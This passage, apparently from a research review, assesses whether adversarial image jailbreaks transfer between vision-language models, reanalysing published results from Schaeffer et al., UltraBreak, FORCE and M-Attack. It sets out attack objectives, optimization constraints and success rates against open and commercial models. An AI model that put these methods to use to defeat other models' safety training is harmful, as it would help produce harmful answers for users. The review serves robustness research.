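These explanations are compatible. The optimizer can adjust millions of values in an image, so it can reach many solutions. Most of them could depend on how the surrogate happens to arrange its vectors, and those would probably fail if that arrangement changed. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Robust Transfer Attacks via Parameter and Representation Perturbations*, combine two of the explanations by attributing poor transfer to differences between models in both decision boundaries and internal representations. They look for attacks that keep working across slightly altered versions of the surrogate, but study only untargeted attacks.

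The attacker's freedom in choosing an image is the weakest explanation on its own. An attacker has just as many images to choose from when the target is a near-copy of the surrogate, yet those are the targets on which images partly worked. The ResNet18 experiment is also evidence against this explanation. The deeper layers of that network contain fewer values than the first one, so attacks on them have less freedom and should transfer better if the explanation is right, but they transferred worse.

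Fragility explains why transfer faded over later checkpoints of the same model, and why adding noise to a surrogate's weights helped images survive fine-tuning. It explains less about transfer between unrelated models, because making an image tolerate slightly larger weight changes doesn't prepare it for a different projector and language backbone. FORCE's small gains on the harder targets are consistent with this. Fragility also doesn't explain why initializing the projector differently stopped transfer completely in the 2024 experiments, while extra training data only weakened it.

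The idea that VLMs represent images differently explains both of those results, as well as why text suffixes succeeded on VLMs where images had failed. It has the best support of the three for adapter-based models, despite the problem with Chameleon. Unlike the other two, it also predicts that aligning two models' representations should restore transfer without changing the number of pixels or the optimization method. The abstract of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* reports that this works for image jailbreaks.

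## Would more surrogate models or stronger optimization overturn the result?

Better optimization has already overturned part of the result. An image that Cui and colleagues optimized on one open VLM raised the rate of harmful answers on open VLMs from unrelated developers. The attack relied on an added text instruction, and it had almost no effect on the strongest commercial models they tested. Adding more surrogate models has achieved less so far. Images optimized on three newer models mostly fail on a fourth, and no published jailbreak seems to have used dozens of diverse VLMs as surrogates.

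### Would a hundred diverse surrogates help?

The best case for very large ensembles comes from an easier task. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, made faint changes to photographs so that classifiers would see a chosen object, such as a ship, that wasn't there. They used up to 64 classifiers as surrogates. Success on other classifiers grew with the logarithm of the number of surrogates, T:

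ASR = α log T + C

Each doubling of the ensemble adds the same number of percentage points to the attack's success rate, whether it goes from 1 to 2 surrogates or from 32 to 64. The researchers also tested the altered photographs on three open VLMs. The attack rarely worked with small ensembles, but its success rate rose as the ensemble grew, much faster for some VLMs than for others. With CLIP-type encoders as surrogates, the attack fooled GPT-4o more than 90% of the time. An attack that fails with eight surrogates could therefore still succeed with 64.

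Jailbreaks may not follow the same law. Every VLM learns to describe what an image shows, so attacks on object recognition can target an ability the models share. Whether a hundred surrogates would help with jailbreaks depends on whether VLMs also share a weakness that a jailbreak image could exploit.

A small change to the previous section's ensemble example shows why. There, the internal directions to which the models were most sensitive had nothing in common (c = 0 below). Suppose instead that each direction has a small component c along a direction common to all models. The best compromise among T surrogates then does this much harm, as a share of what a change made for one model alone could do:

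harm to each surrogate = √( (1 + (T − 1)c²) / T )

harm to an outside model = c²√T / √(1 + (T − 1)c²)

| Surrogates | Each surrogate, nothing shared | Outside model, nothing shared | Each surrogate, c = 0.1 | Outside model, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | about 0 | 100% | 1% |
| 8 | 35% | about 0 | 37% | 3% |
| 16 | 25% | about 0 | 27% | 4% |
| 100 | 10% | about 0 | 14% | 7% |

Adding surrogates helps only if the models share a flaw. If that flaw is weak, the harm to a model outside the ensemble keeps rising as surrogates are added, toward a ceiling of 10%. With eight surrogates, this case looks nearly the same as having no shared flaw, so ensembles the size of those in the 2024 study could easily miss a weak one.

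In both cases the harm to each surrogate falls as the ensemble grows. The attacker would see slower optimization or a higher final loss. Schaeffer and colleagues saw neither when they went from one surrogate to eight, which suggests that eight VLMs barely restrict the image. If optimization became harder with 16 or 64, the ensemble would be ruling out some of the images that work on only a few models. That would be encouraging, but it wouldn't prove that the models share a weakness, because optimization also gets harder when they don't. The attacker would also have to track the loss on models outside the ensemble. If that loss falls while the surrogates' loss rises, the image is moving toward a common weakness.

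The difficulty could also come from the optimizer. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different classifiers cancel out more as the ensemble grows. With a common method, the average gradient eventually shrank to almost nothing and the image stopped improving. Methods that favor agreement between the models' gradients avoided this. If an attack on a hundred VLMs stalled, it would therefore be poor evidence that no shared solution exists, unless the attacker had tried such a method.

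Their theory also points to a cheaper option than collecting surrogates. Suppose the surrogates are independent draws from the same population as the target. Under idealized conditions, the image's average loss over that population then exceeds the best achievable loss by about

D / (2T)

where D is the number of values the attacker can adjust. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, D is 786,432, and the formula gives an excess of about 49,000 for eight surrogates. No real attack has a loss anywhere near that. The formula holds only for very large T, and Liu and colleagues caution that it doesn't directly describe their measurements, in which the loss fell much faster. The proportion is still suggestive, because cutting the number of free values by a factor of ten should help as much as using ten times as many surrogates.

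### Number and similarity

A hundred surrogates can also amount to far fewer. Developers of open VLMs reuse a small number of encoders and language models, so their models tend to share quirks. By the standard formula for correlated samples, T surrogates with an average correlation of ρ are worth

T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, a hundred surrogates are worth about two.

Experiments that enlarge an ensemble usually also change how closely it resembles the target. Niu and colleagues credited the number of surrogates for better transfer when they added the Llama 2 version of MiniGPT-4 to the two Vicuna versions. But two of their four targets, mPLUG-Owl2 and MiniGPT-v2, were also built on Llama 2, so the third surrogate made the ensemble both larger and more like those targets. The 2024 experiments on near-copies also changed both size and resemblance, but in opposite directions,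 because the larger ensembles included models less closely related to the target.

A controlled experiment would compare attacks optimized on, say, 4, 16 and 64 surrogates that share the target's language backbone, then repeat the comparison with surrogates that share only its vision backbone and with surrogates that share neither. If success rose with the number of surrogates only in the first case, it would mean attackers need surrogates with the target's language backbone more than they need a large ensemble.

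Such an experiment costs less than it did in 2024, when the code of Schaeffer and colleagues needed a separate 80-gigabyte GPU for each surrogate. The largest ensemble in *VisInject* (2026) contains four VLMs of 1 to 3 billion parameters and takes up about 19 gigabytes in total. At that rate one large GPU could hold about 16 models. (*VisInject* is about inserting a chosen phrase into answers to harmless questions, not about jailbreaks.)

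### Ensembles of three newer models

The most direct recent test of ensembles is *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used four VLMs from different developers, optimizing an image on three and testing it on the fourth, with each model held out in turn. They added a little random noise at every step so that the attack would still work after the image was saved as an ordinary file. The requests came from SafeBench, a different benchmark from the one of the same name that Cui and colleagues used. The researchers used a safety classifier, Llama Guard, to evaluate each answer without giving the classifier the request.

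| Target model | No attack | Image from the other three models | Text-only attack | Image when the target was also a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 1.9% | 2.3% | 40.1% | 32–83% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 2.9% | 5.0% | 14.7% | 45–82% |
| Qwen2-VL (2B) | 3.4% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 32–54% |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 18.5% | 31.4% | 45.3% | 71–96% |

The images worked on every surrogate but had almost no effect on three of the four held-out models. A second version, in which the target answer varied from step to step, scored 2.1%, 5.0%, 2.1% and 32.2% on the held-out models. Rahmatullaev and colleagues present these results in the abstract as a demonstration of transfer to unseen architectures, but in the body of the paper they confirm a trend only for LLaVA.

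The 13-point gain on LLaVA may be real, but a text-only attack that simply starts the model's answer with an agreeing phrase did better than the image. Part of the gain could also come from adding a picture of any kind, since the no-attack rate was measured on questions sent without one. The failures on the other three models are more informative, because a universal text suffix raised the rate on all four models to between 24% and 40%, so the targets were not generally hard to jailbreak. These results match the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues found, but with newer models and a different judge.

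### Images paired with text suffixes

Another approach is to optimize an image and a text suffix together. In *Align is not Enough*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) alternated between updating the two on a single surrogate. At each step, they averaged in gradients from nearby images and suffixes to avoid overly specific solutions. They tested the pairs on many open VLMs and had GPT-4 judge whether the answers fulfilled the requests.

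With LLaVA-7B as the surrogate, the image and suffix together succeeded on 55% of requests to MiniGPT-v2 and 64% to MiniGPT-4. Those rates fell to 15% and 27% when the researchers left the suffix out of the optimization, and to 25% and 32% when they left out the image, so most of the success came from combining the two. The comparison includes no rates without an attack, so we don't know how much of the success was transfer. The pairs had little effect on GPT-4o, where they succeeded on 2–4% of requests even when the prompt also contained one to three worked examples. Images alone had a 0% success rate on GPT-4o.

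The results also help explain mPLUG-Owl2, the one target where the transfer reported by Niu and colleagues was hard to attribute to something else. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried four older attacks on it: an image and a GCG suffix from each of two surrogates. All four scored between 60% and 66%. mPLUG-Owl2 probably answers most AdvBench requests whatever accompanies them, since four such different inputs would be unlikely to transfer equally well. If so, transfer isn't needed to explain the 55% that Niu and colleagues reported. A test with no attack would confirm this.

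### A more constrained image from one surrogate

UltraBreak, a method by Cui and colleagues, uses one surrogate, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL, instead of a large ensemble. But it allows far fewer kinds of image and doesn't require answers to be as exact.

The first restriction requires the pattern to keep working when the optimizer randomly moves, rotates and resizes it. This rules out patterns that depend on how particular pixels line up with the surrogate's patches. The second is a penalty on total variation, the sum of the differences between neighboring pixels. A row of pixels with the values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1, although both rows contain the same number of bright pixels. The penalty discourages fine speckle, which Lin and colleagues identified as a fragile part of ordinary jailbreak images. Cui and colleagues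 also keep pixel values away from the extremes.

Under these restrictions, the images contained smooth shapes that resemble letters instead of noise. Cui and colleagues suggest that such shapes transfer because VLMs are generally trained to read text and recognize patterns. If so, the image relies on abilities that VLMs share rather than on quirks of one projector.

The restrictions also make the optimization harder, and the other half of the method is meant to compensate. Under the usual loss, the attack gets no credit if the wanted answer begins with "Sure" and the model is about to write "Certainly". UltraBreak compares meanings instead:

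loss = average over t of [ 1 − cos( μ_t , Σ(j ≥ t) w_tj · e_j ) ]

Here e_j is the embedding of the j-th wanted token, and μ_t is the probability-weighted average embedding of the tokens the model might write at position t. The weights w_tj are larger for whichever remaining wanted token is closest to what the model is about to write. "Certainly" now gets partial credit because its embedding is close to that of "Sure". This should help transfer, since two VLMs may both comply with a request but rarely use the same words. It also smooths the loss, so the optimizer is less likely to get stuck.

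Cui and colleagues tested the parts separately on 315 SafeBench requests that they hadn't used in the optimization. In every version, the request came with a short text instruction on how to begin the answer.

| Version | ASR on the surrogate | Average ASR on four other open VLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Text instruction, no image | 15.9% | 40.8% |
| Image without the restrictions | 89.8% | 52.0% |
| Image with the restrictions but the usual loss | 72.4% | 55.8% |
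| Full method | 81.6% | 71.8% |

Of the three images, the unrestricted one worked best on the surrogate and worst on other models, which is consistent with overfitting. Each half of the method alone improved transfer only slightly.

### What the image adds to the text

Compared with no attack at all, the full method produced large gains.

| Test | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench, five open targets | 5.96% | 52.19% |
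| SafeBench, five open targets | 40.57% | 71.05% |
| MM-SafetyBench, five open targets | 35.10% | 58.50% |
| Mixed requests, three closed targets | 20.00% | 32.26% |

These figures combine the effects of the image and the added text. On AdvBench, the experiment without the image separates the two effects for four of the five open targets. The table also gives scores from StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that rates from 0 to 1 how specific and convincing a harmful answer is.

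| Target model | No attack | Text alone | Text and image | StrongREJECT, no attack | StrongREJECT, text and image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92% | 10.38% | 71.92% | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.00% | 0.38% | 35.77% | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| LLaVA 1.6 | 21.35% | 91.15% | 92.88% | 0.18 | 0.79 |
| GLM-4.1V | 2.12% | 2.12% | 30.00% | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Kimi-VL | 4.42% | not reported | 30.38% | not reported | not reported |

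On LLaVA, the text alone produced nearly all of the increase, and the image added less than 2 points. LLaVA's score of 0.79, the highest in the table, is therefore not evidence about images. On the other three models, the text alone had little effect, and the image added 62, 35 and 28 points. On average across the four models, the attack raised the rate by 51 points, 20 from the text alone and 31 from the image.

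Those 31 points depend on the pattern in the picture, not just on the presence of a picture. With the same text, the unrestricted image reached 28% on Qwen-VL-Chat, 2% on Qwen2.5-VL and 9% on GLM-4.1V, while the restricted image scored two to fifteen times as high.

Two of these targets, Qwen-VL-Chat and Qwen2.5-VL, belong to the surrogate's family, and the image helped most on them. Cui and colleagues note that the three Qwen models come from separate training pipelines, but the models may still resemble each other more than they resemble VLMs from other developers. GLM-4.1V is stronger evidence of transfer because it comes from a different developer. It refused about 98% of AdvBench requests with or without the added text, but answered 30% with the image. Its StrongREJECT score rose from 0.02 to 0.19, so at least some of those answers had useful detail. Schaeffer and colleagues found no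 comparable transfer between unrelated models.

The tests used only one optimized image per configuration, so nobody knows how much the results would vary between optimization runs. The judge was a version of the HarmBench classifier, which Schaeffer and colleagues had rejected as unreliable. The StrongREJECT scores show the same pattern, so the judge probably didn't create the effect, though it may have exaggerated it.

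On GLM-4.1V, the result also depends on the baseline. The model gave harmful answers to 46% of SafeBench requests with no attack, 8% with the added text alone, and 66% with both the text and the image. The text alone evidently made the model more likely to refuse. Adding the image therefore raised the rate by 58 points relative to the text alone, but the full attack raised it by only 20 points relative to no attack, which is the comparison that matters to an attacker.

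Images optimized on other surrogates also transferred, but less well when the surrogate was LLaVA 1.6. Transfer generally improved with a larger surrogate and weakened with a larger target.

### Closed models

The three closed models in the main test, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were all small and inexpensive. The attack raised their rates of harmful answers from 26% to 39%, from 28% to 42% and from 6% to 16%, respectively. With roughly 50 requests per model, that is about 18 more harmful answers out of 150. That is probably more than chance, but Cui and colleagues didn't report how well the text instruction works alone on these models, so it's unclear how much of the increase came from the image. They also left out the most harmful requests, partly to avoid being blocked by the providers.

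The attack had no clear effect on larger models. GPT-5 went from 24% to 26%, a difference of one answer in 50, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 30% to 20%. Cui and colleagues attribute this to the size gap between these models and the surrogate. That would fit their results with open models, but the commercial models also differ in architecture, safety training and filtering, and nobody has separated the effects of these differences.

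### A high transfer rate without jailbreaks

Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, report a transfer success rate of 64.18% for an image made on MiniGPT-4. Their method doesn't need gradients. It adds a small random pattern Δ to the image, subtracts the same pattern from another copy, and compares the two losses:

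estimated gradient = [ L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ) ] / (2hΔ)

where x is the image and h a small number. The method needs no access to the weights, but it does need the probability that the model assigns to the wanted text, which a service that returns only finished answers doesn't reveal.

The 64.18% is the share of InstructBLIP's text continuations that an automatic classifier rated toxic in at least one respect. The prompts were 1,225 openings chosen to draw out toxic language, not requests for harmful help. The attack raised the rate by 30 points, from 34.2%. The two models have the same language backbone, Vicuna-13B. Guan and colleagues reported the best result from four limits on distortion, and the rate at the other three was 56–57%.

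| Image made on | MiniGPT-4 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 34.8% | 34.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 54.1% | 64.2% | 61.5% |
| InstructBLIP | 46.7% | 64.0% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA | 47.8% | 63.1% | 61.4% |

The high rates in the LLaVA column may not be due to the optimized patterns, although they look like strong transfer because this version of LLaVA has a different language backbone, Llama 2 Chat. Images from all three surrogates, at all four limits on distortion, gave rates between 60% and 62%, and images made on LLaVA itself did no better than the rest. If the optimized patterns were responsible, one would expect LLaVA's own images and larger distortions to have a stronger effect. Some feature common to all the attacked runs, such as the presence of any noisy picture, may have raised the rate instead. A picture with random noise of the same strength would test this, but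 the study reports no such control.

Guan and colleagues measured compliance with AdvBench requests by hand and found success rates of 60–83%. But they tested those images on the same models they had used to make them, so the paper has no result on jailbreak transfer.

### Images guided by the target's answers

The newest claim of transfer comes from Zhang and colleagues, who ran their experiments in September and October 2026. They optimize two jailbreak images on a surrogate, Qwen3-VL, and then look for a curved path between them along which every image works. They steer the path with two small classifiers for each target model, one predicting whether the model will refuse when given an image and the other whether its answer will be harmful.

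| Attack | Qwen3-VL-8B (surrogate) | InternVL3.5-8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request as plain text | 5.9% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| FORCE | 72.5% | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| Full method | 74.6% | 70.0% | 78.6% |
| Without the refusal classifiers | 75.9% | 39.3% | 55.6% |
| Without the harmfulness classifiers | 79.3% | 54.9% | 54.0% |

To train the classifiers, the attacker has to collect the target's responses to many attack images, so the final image is partly optimized against an imitation of the target. This is a practical threat, but it isn't the kind of transfer Schaeffer and colleagues tested. Removing either kind of classifier lowered scores by 15 to 31 points on the targets but didn't lower them on the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues didn't remove both at once, so the table doesn't show how much transfer remains without any classifiers.

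The same applies to their results on closed models. They report 42% on GPT-5.6 and 47% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 17% and 20% for FigStep. These rates are much higher than any Cui and colleagues reached on frontier models, but an attacker without extensive access to the target could not reproduce them. The comparison also doesn't include a rate without an attack.

The row for FORCE is the most surprising, because that method uses no information from the targets. If it does raise the success rate from 5% to 66% and 75% on two unrelated models, it is the strongest evidence of transfer so far. It is hard to reconcile with the original FORCE paper, where up to 100 images together reached 11% on Qwen2.5-VL. The choice of requests may explain part of the gap. They came from MM-SafetyBench, which includes legal, financial and health advice. Cui and colleagues dropped those three topics from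 SafeBench because what counts as harmful there may reasonably differ between models. In one category, government decisions, FORCE succeeded on 36% of requests to the model it was optimized on and on 78% and 79% to the other two. If the attack worked because of that optimization, its success rate should not be twice as high on other models. As with Guan and colleagues' results, a run with ordinary pictures would show whether the optimization matters.

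Zhang and colleagues also made a single image to use with every request. On 40 new requests, it worked 34 times on Qwen3-VL and 22 times on InternVL3.5. That would make it a universal jailbreak that also transfers. However, the objective they give for such images again includes the target's classifiers, and they report no baseline for InternVL3.5 on those 40 requests.

### How much of the 2024 finding still holds

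The finding about ordinary optimization still holds. Images optimized for exact answers, without restrictions on the pattern, work on their surrogates but rarely on other models, and the ensembles of Rahmatullaev and colleagues extend this finding to newer VLMs. The broader conclusion that an image can transfer only between nearly identical models no longer holds, mainly because of the GLM-4.1V result. But that transfer needed an added text instruction, worked on about a third of AdvBench requests on the better-defended open models, and has not extended to the largest commercial models unless the attack also used those models' own answers.

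It is still unclear whether the method or the models explain the different result. Cui and colleagues changed the loss, the allowed images, the prompt, the judge and the set of VLMs all at once relative to the 2024 study. Their unrestricted image offers a partial check because it transferred much less, but it was also paired with the added text.

The deciding test would run UltraBreak and FORCE on the original 40 or so models, using the original AdvBench split and the harmful-yet-helpful score. Each target would answer the same requests under five conditions: with nothing added, with the added text, with the text and an ordinary picture, with the text and the optimized image, and with the optimized image but no added text, as Schaeffer and colleagues used theirs. If the judge they used is no longer available, a newer one would have to rescore the 2024 answers to make the scores comparable.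 A single pairing on 104 test requests can't reliably detect a gain smaller than about 12 points, so the experiment would need several images per surrogate.

The Prismatic models would be especially useful for testing the new methods. If jailbreaks began to transfer between even some pairs of these models, researchers could then tell whether a shared vision encoder or a shared language model makes transfer more likely.

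## What do the negative results rule out, and how were they received?

When researchers optimized universal jailbreak images in the standard way on the open adapter-based VLMs of 2024, the images rarely jailbroke models that differed much from the surrogates. This result does not rule out transferable image jailbreaks, nor does it show that VLMs are robust, that closed systems are safe, or that newer models behave the same way.

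The narrow claim is still useful because it rules out the easiest attack. An attacker could not expect to download a popular open VLM and use an image optimized on it with the usual loss to jailbreak an unrelated model. Nor could they post such an image online and expect it to work on any assistant that opened it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that other papers on attacking VLMs commonly use the same loss, so their result applies to ordinary practice at the time.

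### Does a transferable image exist?

Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that transfer attacks on VLMs don't exist, only that they were "largely unsuccessful despite serious efforts". They add that limited computing power kept them from trying more sophisticated attacks, and that their findings might have been significantly different if they had optimized the images another way. Cui and colleagues later achieved partial transfer with a restricted image and an added text instruction, which shows that this caution was justified.

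The sheer number of failures can make the 2024 result look more conclusive than it is. Thirty surrogates with 29 possible targets each give up to 870 pairings. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate that is still consistent with the failures, at 95% confidence, is

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Treating all 870 attempts as independent gives a limit of about 0.3%, which is too low because an image optimized on one surrogate appears in up to 29 of them. If the image depends on some quirk of that surrogate, it will probably fail in all of them. Counting each surrogate once gives n = 30 and a limit of about 10%. Even that is too low, because the surrogates resemble one another. Of the 30, 28 come from the Prismatic suite and share three kinds of vision backbone, and half use some version of Llama 2 as their language backbone.

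A more serious problem is that all the failures came from the same method. The researchers varied the surrogates, the requests and the starting image, but they always used the same loss and optimizer and never restricted what kind of pattern could appear. Adding more surrogates would therefore have given more evidence only about this method.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone initially gives three possibilities equal weight and then learns that the recipe failed on 30 surrogates, treated as independent for simplicity.

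| Possibility | Probability before | Chance of 30 failures | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferable images exist, and the recipe finds one on a fifth of surrogates | 33% | 0.8^30 = 0.1% | 0.06% |
| Transferable images exist, but the recipe never finds them | 33% | 100% | about 50% |
| No transferable image exists | 33% | 100% | about 50% |

The failures make it very unlikely that the attack method occasionally produces images that transfer. They don't show whether such images exist and the method always misses them, or whether there are none to find. Even 300 failures wouldn't settle that question, and only a different method could.

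An optimizer also returns only one of the many images that would jailbreak its surrogate model. Zhang and colleagues sampled 21 images on a straight line between their two jailbreak images for Qwen3-VL, and 12 worked. When they sampled along an optimized curve between the two images instead, all 21 worked. The images that jailbreak that model therefore include connected families, and one member's failure to transfer is weak evidence about images far from it.

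Research on a different kind of attack shows how much the choice of method can matter. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), Li, Zhao and colleagues slightly altered photographs so that closed VLMs would describe a different picture chosen by the attacker. They compared their method, M-Attack, with four older ones on 100 photographs.

| Method | Surrogates | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 |
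|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM (without queries to the target) | One CLIP-type encoder; three tried in turn | 2% with each | 0–1% | 0–1% |
| AdvDiffVLM | Ensemble | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| SSA-CWA | Ensemble | 9% | 4% | 5% |
| AnyAttack | Ensemble | 42% | 48% | 23% |
| M-Attack | The same three encoders together | 95% | 78% | 29% |

AttackVLM succeeded on GPT-4o only 2% of the time with each of three surrogate encoders, while M-Attack reached 95% using the same three. A researcher who had only the AttackVLM results could have wrongly concluded that GPT-4o resists this kind of attack. M-Attack uses the encoders jointly and compares random crops of the photograph, instead of the whole photograph, with the target picture. Without the ensemble, success fell by about 40%, and without the cropping most attacks failed.

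The 2024 study's images jailbroke every surrogate, which counts in its favor because it shows that the optimizer was powerful. But it doesn't show that the method was optimizing for the kind of image that transfers. In Li and colleagues' comparison, matching whole pictures instead of crops gave the closest match on average but the worst transfer.

### Robust against what?

In the abstract, Schaeffer and colleagues write that their results suggest VLMs "may be more robust to gradient-based transfer attacks" than language models and image classifiers. In the introduction, they write "are" instead of "may be". Both sentences concern only transferred attacks. The researchers jailbroke every model they attacked directly, usually quickly, whether or not its language backbone had gone through safety training.

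Transfer depends on both the model an image was made for and the model it is tried on. If an image made to jailbreak model A fails on model B, that is evidence that the two models differ in some way that affects whether the image works. It is hardly evidence that B is hard to jailbreak, since both models could be easy to jailbreak with images made for them.

Gupta and colleagues found text suffixes that did transfer among the Prismatic models. An attacker who can add text to a request therefore has a better option than the images from the 2024 study.

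The lack of transfer does not protect models whose weights are published, because an attacker can optimize an image directly on them. Schaeffer and colleagues did not find VLMs to be robust. They conclude that defenses should include a way to detect input images that jailbreak the model, and they call for work on making VLMs themselves harder to attack.

### Closed systems and newer models

Schaeffer and colleagues introduce their subject with Claude 3, GPT-4V and Gemini Pro, and write that the companies behind such systems need confidence that their models can withstand malicious users. But they tested transfer only to open models, so the study did not measure how vulnerable any commercial system is to transferred images.

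Other studies tested commercial systems. Chen and colleagues got no harmful answers from GPT-4V with two older optimized images, and the attack by Cui and colleagues had no clear effect on GPT-5. These results are consistent with the 2024 finding, but the images may have had some effect that the companies' filters and safety training contained. This is less of a concern in the 2024 experiments because their targets were weakly defended, but for the same reason those experiments can't stand in for tests of commercial systems.

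An attacker can also query a closed system and learn from its answers, rather than making images entirely on other models. Zhang and colleagues did this when they trained small classifiers to predict each target's behavior. The 2024 study didn't test attacks of this kind.

The result may also not hold for later models. The Prismatic models had language backbones of 2 to 13 billion parameters. Schaeffer and colleagues' overview of well-known open VLMs, including BLIP-2, LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat, lists none that had received safety training as a VLM, as distinct from earlier safety training of the language backbone. Training a VLM to refuse harmful requests paired with many kinds of images might make transfer even rarer.

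Transfer could also become more common. Under the explanation proposed by Gupta and colleagues, image jailbreaks would start to transfer if developers trained on increasingly similar data and their models came to represent images in increasingly similar ways. The four newer VLMs that Rahmatullaev and colleagues tested show little sign of this so far, but they are a small sample of the models released since 2024.

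### Images that change what a closed model sees

Some transferred images do affect closed systems. M-Attack uses only open image encoders, and it changed how several commercial models described images.

The attacker starts with a photograph A and picks another picture B. An image encoder f gives pictures with similar content vectors that point in similar directions. At each step the attacker takes a random crop of A and changes its pixels slightly to increase

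average over encoders of cos( f(crop of A), f(B) )

Because the crop keeps moving, the content of B has to be recognizable in many overlapping parts of the photograph. Li and colleagues chose this approach after finding that the patterns in failed attacks resembled evenly spread noise. The closed models often detected that something was wrong with those pictures but didn't identify what the attacker intended. Depending on the method and the model, between 6% and 76% of the descriptions after a failed attack used vague words like "blurry" or "abstract".

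To score M-Attack, the researchers had the same closed model describe both the altered photograph and picture B. They counted an attack as successful if an automatic similarity rating of the two descriptions exceeded 0.3. They also labeled each picture B by hand with several keywords and checked how many matched the description of the altered photograph.

| Target model | Similar description | At least one keyword in four | At least half the keywords | All keywords |
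|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |

The headline rate of 95% therefore comes from a lenient test. On GPT-4o, the attack conveyed everything in the chosen picture only 13% of the time. Still, chance matches can't account for its 82% rate at the loosest keyword threshold, since AttackVLM, which hardly works on GPT-4o, reached that threshold on only 7–9% of photographs. The success rate also depends on how visible the changes are allowed to be. When the researchers cut the limit on pixel changes to a quarter of its original value, the rate of similar descriptions on GPT-4o fell from 95% to 26%.

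The reasoning models were no better at resisting the attack. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because a reasoning model probably shares its vision components with its ordinary counterpart and reasons only in text, so it has already misread the image by the time it starts to reason.

All these models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the systems on sale now. But the results agree with those of Liu and colleagues, who also fooled GPT-4o more than 90% of the time with CLIP-type surrogates. The 2024 study does not show that optimized images fail to transfer from open models to closed ones.

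### Why a wrong description is not a jailbreak

Results on GPT-4o also show how different the two goals are. M-Attack changed GPT-4o's descriptions 95% of the time, whereas the jailbreak images that Wang, Hu and colleagues made on open VLMs had a 0% success rate on it without a text suffix. The two studies used different surrogates and methods, so the gap doesn't exactly measure the difference between the goals, though there are good reasons to expect a large difference.

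M-Attack's objective involves only image encoders, with no harmful request, answer or language model. The attacker alters a photograph to look like a different picture, one that developers have trained every VLM to describe correctly, so the attack in a sense relies on the target model's normal behavior. A jailbreak image, by contrast, has to make the language backbone do something its developers trained it not to do, and no ordinary picture has "comply with this request" as its correct description.

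An attacker could try to turn one kind of attack into the other by choosing a picture B that makes the model comply. Suppose the model sees B in a share s of cases and otherwise sees something harmless. Then

harmful answers = s × r(B) + (1 − s) × r(harmless picture)

where r is the rate at which the model gives harmful answers when someone openly shows it that picture. If the model refuses 98% of harmful requests whatever picture comes with them, both values of r are 2%. The total is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 2% = 2%, so an attack that works 95% of the time has gained nothing. If B raises the rate to 30% when shown openly, the total is 0.95 × 30% + 0.05 × 2% = 28.6%, slightly less than the attacker would get by simply uploading B.

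The calculation assumes that a fooled model responds just as it would to the real picture B. If so, changing what a model sees can disguise a picture that already works as a jailbreak, but it can't create one. The attacker still needs such a picture, and in the 2024 study, ordinary optimization failed to find one that works on many models.

Wrong descriptions can also do harm. Li and colleagues mention misinformation, and a company that uses a VLM to screen photographs or operate a computer would be acting on false reports. This harm is a reason to take these attacks seriously, but not to count them as evidence against the finding on jailbreaks.

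### One study, two titles

Schaeffer and colleagues presented their 2024 study under two titles, so it could be mistaken for two separate negative results. The original title was about when universal image jailbreaks transfer, and the later one is about failures to find transferable ones. In December 2024, at the major machine-learning conference NeurIPS, they gave a talk under the original title at a workshop on multimodal foundation models and presented a poster under the new title at a workshop on safe and trustworthy agents. The listing for a third workshop, on red-teaming generative AI, also has the new title. ICLR then accepted the paper as a poster for its 2025 conference.

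The original title, a question, implies that image jailbreaks sometimes transfer, and the experiments found that they do when the models are nearly identical. The later title fits the disclaimer better because it reports a failed search without claiming that transferable jailbreaks don't exist. But it leaves out the successes on near-copies, which were the most informative part of the study. The published version keeps the original question as the heading of its main results.

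The paper's own summary, a box of takeaways near the end, adds to the problem by describing transfer between highly similar models as "only partially successful". That is true of images optimized on a single near-copy, but in the same paper, images optimized on eight near-copies scored close to the maximum on every target except the two-stage model. The researchers describe their result more carefully in a table comparing their work with earlier papers on attacking VLMs, where they mark their own transfer results as mixed or unclear. They give a plain "no" to several other studies, including the one by Bailey and colleagues.

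### How later papers use the result

Schaeffer and colleagues ended by asking how images could be optimized so that jailbreaks transfer, ideally to closed models. Researchers who design attacks took up this question. Lin and colleagues cite the study in the paper that introduced FORCE, and Cui and colleagues cite it in their paper on UltraBreak. Zhang and colleagues list poor transfer as one of three weaknesses of existing attacks that their method is meant to fix. Gupta and colleagues instead ask why image jailbreaks fail to transfer when text jailbreaks do.

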